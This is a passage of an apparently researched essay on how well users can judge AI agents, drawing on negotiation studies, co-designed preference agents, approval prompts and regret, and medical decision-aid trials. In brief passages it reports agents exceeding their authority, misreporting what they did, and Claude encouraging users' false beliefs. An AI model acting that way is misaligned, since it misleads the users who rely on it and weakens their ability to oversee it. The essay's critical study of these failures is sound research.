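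That conclusion is plausible, but the study is too small to show that people noticed nothing. A split of 17 to 11 is compatible with anything from a slight preference for the Haiku bundle to a strong preference for the Opus one, and the true difference in satisfaction could be as large as 0.7 points. An average fairness rating near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Someone who made five or six deals and lost about $2.50 on each would be only about $14 worse off, which is easy to overlook when the main aim is to clear out a closet. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude. Still, these ratings would have been little help in working out which agents had negotiated badly.

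None of the four versions included a check-in, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. It probably wouldn't have helped the owner of the ruby, who couldn't have learned from the prompt "Sell the ruby for $35?" that a better agent could have got $65. But another participant's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard that he already owned. He would have spotted that immediately in a check-in, because he knew he owned it and the agent didn't.

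Participants' instructions didn't seem to change the outcome much either. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had set higher asking prices, and the remaining $1 or so wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. Telling an agent how to negotiate may make people feel that they are steering it without affecting the result.

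Mittal and colleagues give another reason to distrust a rating made as soon as a task ends. They used the Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. They showed examples to 73 experienced users. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If the participants are right, people will often give their ratings before they discover the worst failures.

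Participants judged written scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did people who only thought it could happen. Perhaps experience teaches people what to look for. But people who have missed a failure don't know they have experienced it, which would produce the same pattern.

Ratings of real conversations with Claude can depend heavily on whether users realise they have been badly served, since those who don't are unlikely to complain. Sharma and colleagues examined two groups of such badly served users. In the first, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and most still held them. Their conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average. In the second, users had acted against their own values, and their conversations received a thumbs-up far less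 often. The low ratings in the second group are hardly surprising, because the researchers often identified these users by their expressions of regret.

### Trusting an agent you helped to make

Having users help design an agent is one way to make it do what they want. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in the UK. Each agent was meant to answer questions about home energy as its owner would. Participants completed a survey about their values, household and home, and a language model turned their answers into a written description. In an interview, they corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own. If the answers differed too much, the software revised the description and the agent answered again.

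Fell later gave the participants and their agents a new set of scenarios. Agreement between a person and their agent ranged from almost none to complete. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The agents never chose a neutral answer, gave strong opinions more often than the participants, and resembled one another more than the participants did.

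Even so, ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell argues that the design process acted as an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen the agent tested on only a few questions and could correct it when it failed. They may also have mistaken general statements for personal insights, wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped make it, and liked its flattering descriptions of them.

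The study had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Participants hadn't seen their agents' answers to the new scenarios, so their trust was understandable. A disagreement also wasn't always the agent's mistake, since some participants had preferred the agent's answer to their own during the interviews and changed their minds.

Dietvorst and colleagues found something similar with their forecasting model. In their third experiment, participants chose a method for a second round of forecasts after learning how the first had gone. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30% chose to accept them unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change them. Influencing the model seems to have improved people's opinion of it, although the second group had also received no feedback on their own forecasting,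 which may have made them overconfident. The better opinion was justified in that experiment, because people who relied on their own forecasts made larger errors. But people who help design an agent may trust it just as readily when it performs poorly.

Fell's participants all initially wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission. Some expected to give it more independence as it earned their trust. If helping to set up an agent makes people trust it before it has proved reliable, they may stop requiring permission too early. A traveller could guard against this by first asking the agent to choose between several cottages that differ in ways they haven't discussed, and checking whether it picks the one they would pick.

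### Would approving an action make a bad outcome easier to bear?

Satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence of how people will feel if something goes wrong. Research on regret suggests two opposite predictions about how an approval step would affect those feelings.

The first prediction, which follows from decision justification theory, is that approval reduces distress because it makes the decision easier to justify. A traveller who read the cottage's description and looked at a map before approving the payment can say they took reasonable care. If the description was misleading, they have little reason to blame themselves.

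The second prediction is that approval increases distress because it gives the user a part in causing the harm. A traveller who approved this particular cottage at a prompt, instead of just asking for a cottage and letting the agent choose, can easily imagine having clicked "Deny". Sharon's distress after agreeing to end her baby's treatment fits this prediction.

Both predictions could be true of the same person, because one is about how good a decision was and the other is about who made it. Which matters more may depend on how the user responded to the prompt.

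| What the traveller did | Can they defend their part in it? | Did they choose this cottage? |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no prompt | Only the decision to rely on the agent | No |
| Clicked "Allow" without reading | Not easily | Yes, at least formally |
| Read the details, then approved | Yes | Yes |

On this reasoning, the traveller who approves without reading is the worst off, because they took part in the decision but can't justify it well. A prompt that people approve by reflex could therefore increase later distress without preventing much harm. A careful review could reduce distress or increase it. People can still blame themselves when there is no prompt, as Summer Yue did for trusting an agent with her real inbox.

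A limited search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment that varied whether people confirmed an agent's action and then measured their regret, self-blame or distress after a bad result. Psychologists or consumer researchers may have run one elsewhere. A study could test whether confirmation affects these feelings by comparing investors who lose the same amount, only some of whom had approved the agent's choice, ideally asking them how they feel both immediately and weeks later.

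Botti's studies of imagined medical decisions lend some support to the second prediction. People who made the choice themselves usually felt worse than people whose doctors explained the options and then decided. But the choice in these studies was between two terrible options, whereas a user answering an approval prompt is usually approving or refusing a single proposal that looks fine.

Real cases show that approving something doesn't prevent regret. Sharma and colleagues describe roughly 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted, mostly involving partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted the message immediately, even though sending it themselves gave them more control than an approval button would. The consequences included arguments, rejection, crying and self-blame.

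The model-written summary of these cases also includes the phrase "you made me do stupid things", so some users apparently blamed Claude even for messages they had chosen to send themselves. The researchers had no comparison group of users whose messages an agent had sent automatically, so their data can't show whether approving the messages increased or reduced users' regret.

### What trials in medicine found

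The closest substantial evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades testing ways to involve patients in decisions. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out the options, explains their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains that these aids supplement a consultation.

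Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including whether to have surgery or be screened for cancer. They compared people who received a decision aid with people who received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing extra.

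Many of the trials measured decisional conflict, the uncertainty people feel about which option to choose. The table gives the average differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Effect of a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +11.9 | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | −10.0 | −12.3 to −7.7 | 58 |
| Conflict from unclear personal values | −7.9 | −9.7 to −6.0 | 55 |
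| Later regret about the decision | −1.2 | −3.1 to +0.6 | 22 |

Decision aids left people better informed and less conflicted but made no detectable difference to regret. Even the most favourable end of the interval is a reduction in regret of only about 3 points. The reviewers express high certainty in this result.

This result is slightly surprising, because researchers often suppose that conflict leads to regret. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* describes how patients who lack the information and support they need feel conflicted and may later regret their decision. If so, a large drop in conflict should reduce regret at least somewhat. Perhaps regret depends more on how the treatment turns out than on how uncertain someone felt beforehand.

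Reducing people's conflict about a decision doesn't reliably make them more satisfied either. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, combined 30 trials with 4,303 cancer patients. Decision aids reduced conflict by 0.23 standard deviations but raised satisfaction by only 0.03. The interval for satisfaction was −0.42 to 0.48, so the aids could have had a moderate effect in either direction.

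Decision aids hardly changed regret on average, a result relevant to both predictions about approval. The aids gave people better grounds for their choices, which should reduce regret if justification matters. They also made people 28% less likely to leave the decision to a clinician, which should increase regret if making the decision oneself matters. Either both effects are small or they roughly cancel out.

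However, the average includes every patient, and most probably had no bad outcome to regret. Suppose one patient in ten has a bad outcome, and a decision aid reduces regret by 10 points among those patients and has no effect on the rest. The average would fall by only 1 point, which is close to what the trials found and too small to distinguish from zero. The trials therefore can't rule out an important effect on the patients whose treatment went badly, who are the people the two predictions are about.

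The comparison with agents is imperfect in other ways. Patients in the usual-care groups could take part in the decision, so no group resembles users whose agent acts without asking. A decision aid lays out several options before anyone has chosen, whereas a confirmation prompt usually appears after the agent has narrowed them to one. A shortlist of cottages with the advantages of each is closer to a decision aid than an "Allow" button. Patients use an aid for one important decision, with a clinician available to answer questions, while an agent's user may face dozens of small decisions a day with nobody to consult.

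The main lesson of the trials for agents is that feeling better informed may not reduce a user's regret. The results are also somewhat reassuring, because giving people a more active role in a serious decision didn't increase their regret on average.

### Measuring feelings over time

People's regret about a decision may grow or fade over time. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* describes a large study of men with prostate cancer, in which the share who regretted their decision rose among those treated with radiotherapy and fell among those whose doctors had monitored the cancer instead of treating it immediately. Another study found that regret among breast cancer patients stayed fairly stable. An experiment that measured regret only once could therefore have reached a different conclusion if it had measured it earlier or later.

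People asked weeks later may also forget some of what went wrong. Mittal and colleagues found that users often couldn't recall the variety of failures they had experienced with agents until they saw specific examples. A general question such as "Do you regret anything the agent did?" could miss a lot, so it would be better to remind people of particular actions and ask about each one.

*Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) describes a plan, published without results, for a four-week experiment on how much control people feel when they use an AI writing assistant for a business consulting task. The groups differ in whether the user or the assistant decides when it makes a suggestion, and in whether users have a little or a lot of power to direct and configure it. Sarraf and Iden predict that people will feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves, and will therefore appreciate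 the assistant's work more. They also predict that letting people steer the assistant will reduce the psychological downsides of having it start the interaction.

The experiment runs for four weeks, while most studies of agents use single sessions, so it could show whether an early feeling of control lasts. It won't test the two predictions about approval, because it measures agency and appreciation but not distress, and because the assistant only makes suggestions, which users can ignore.

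To test those predictions, researchers could compare people who see no prompt, people who see a bare request for approval, and people who see a request with the details they need to judge the action. The questionnaires should measure separately whether people wish the outcome were different, blame themselves for a poor decision, and feel the choice was their own, since approval might reduce one of these and increase another. The experiment would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, and more to allow for people who don't answer the second questionnaire weeks later.
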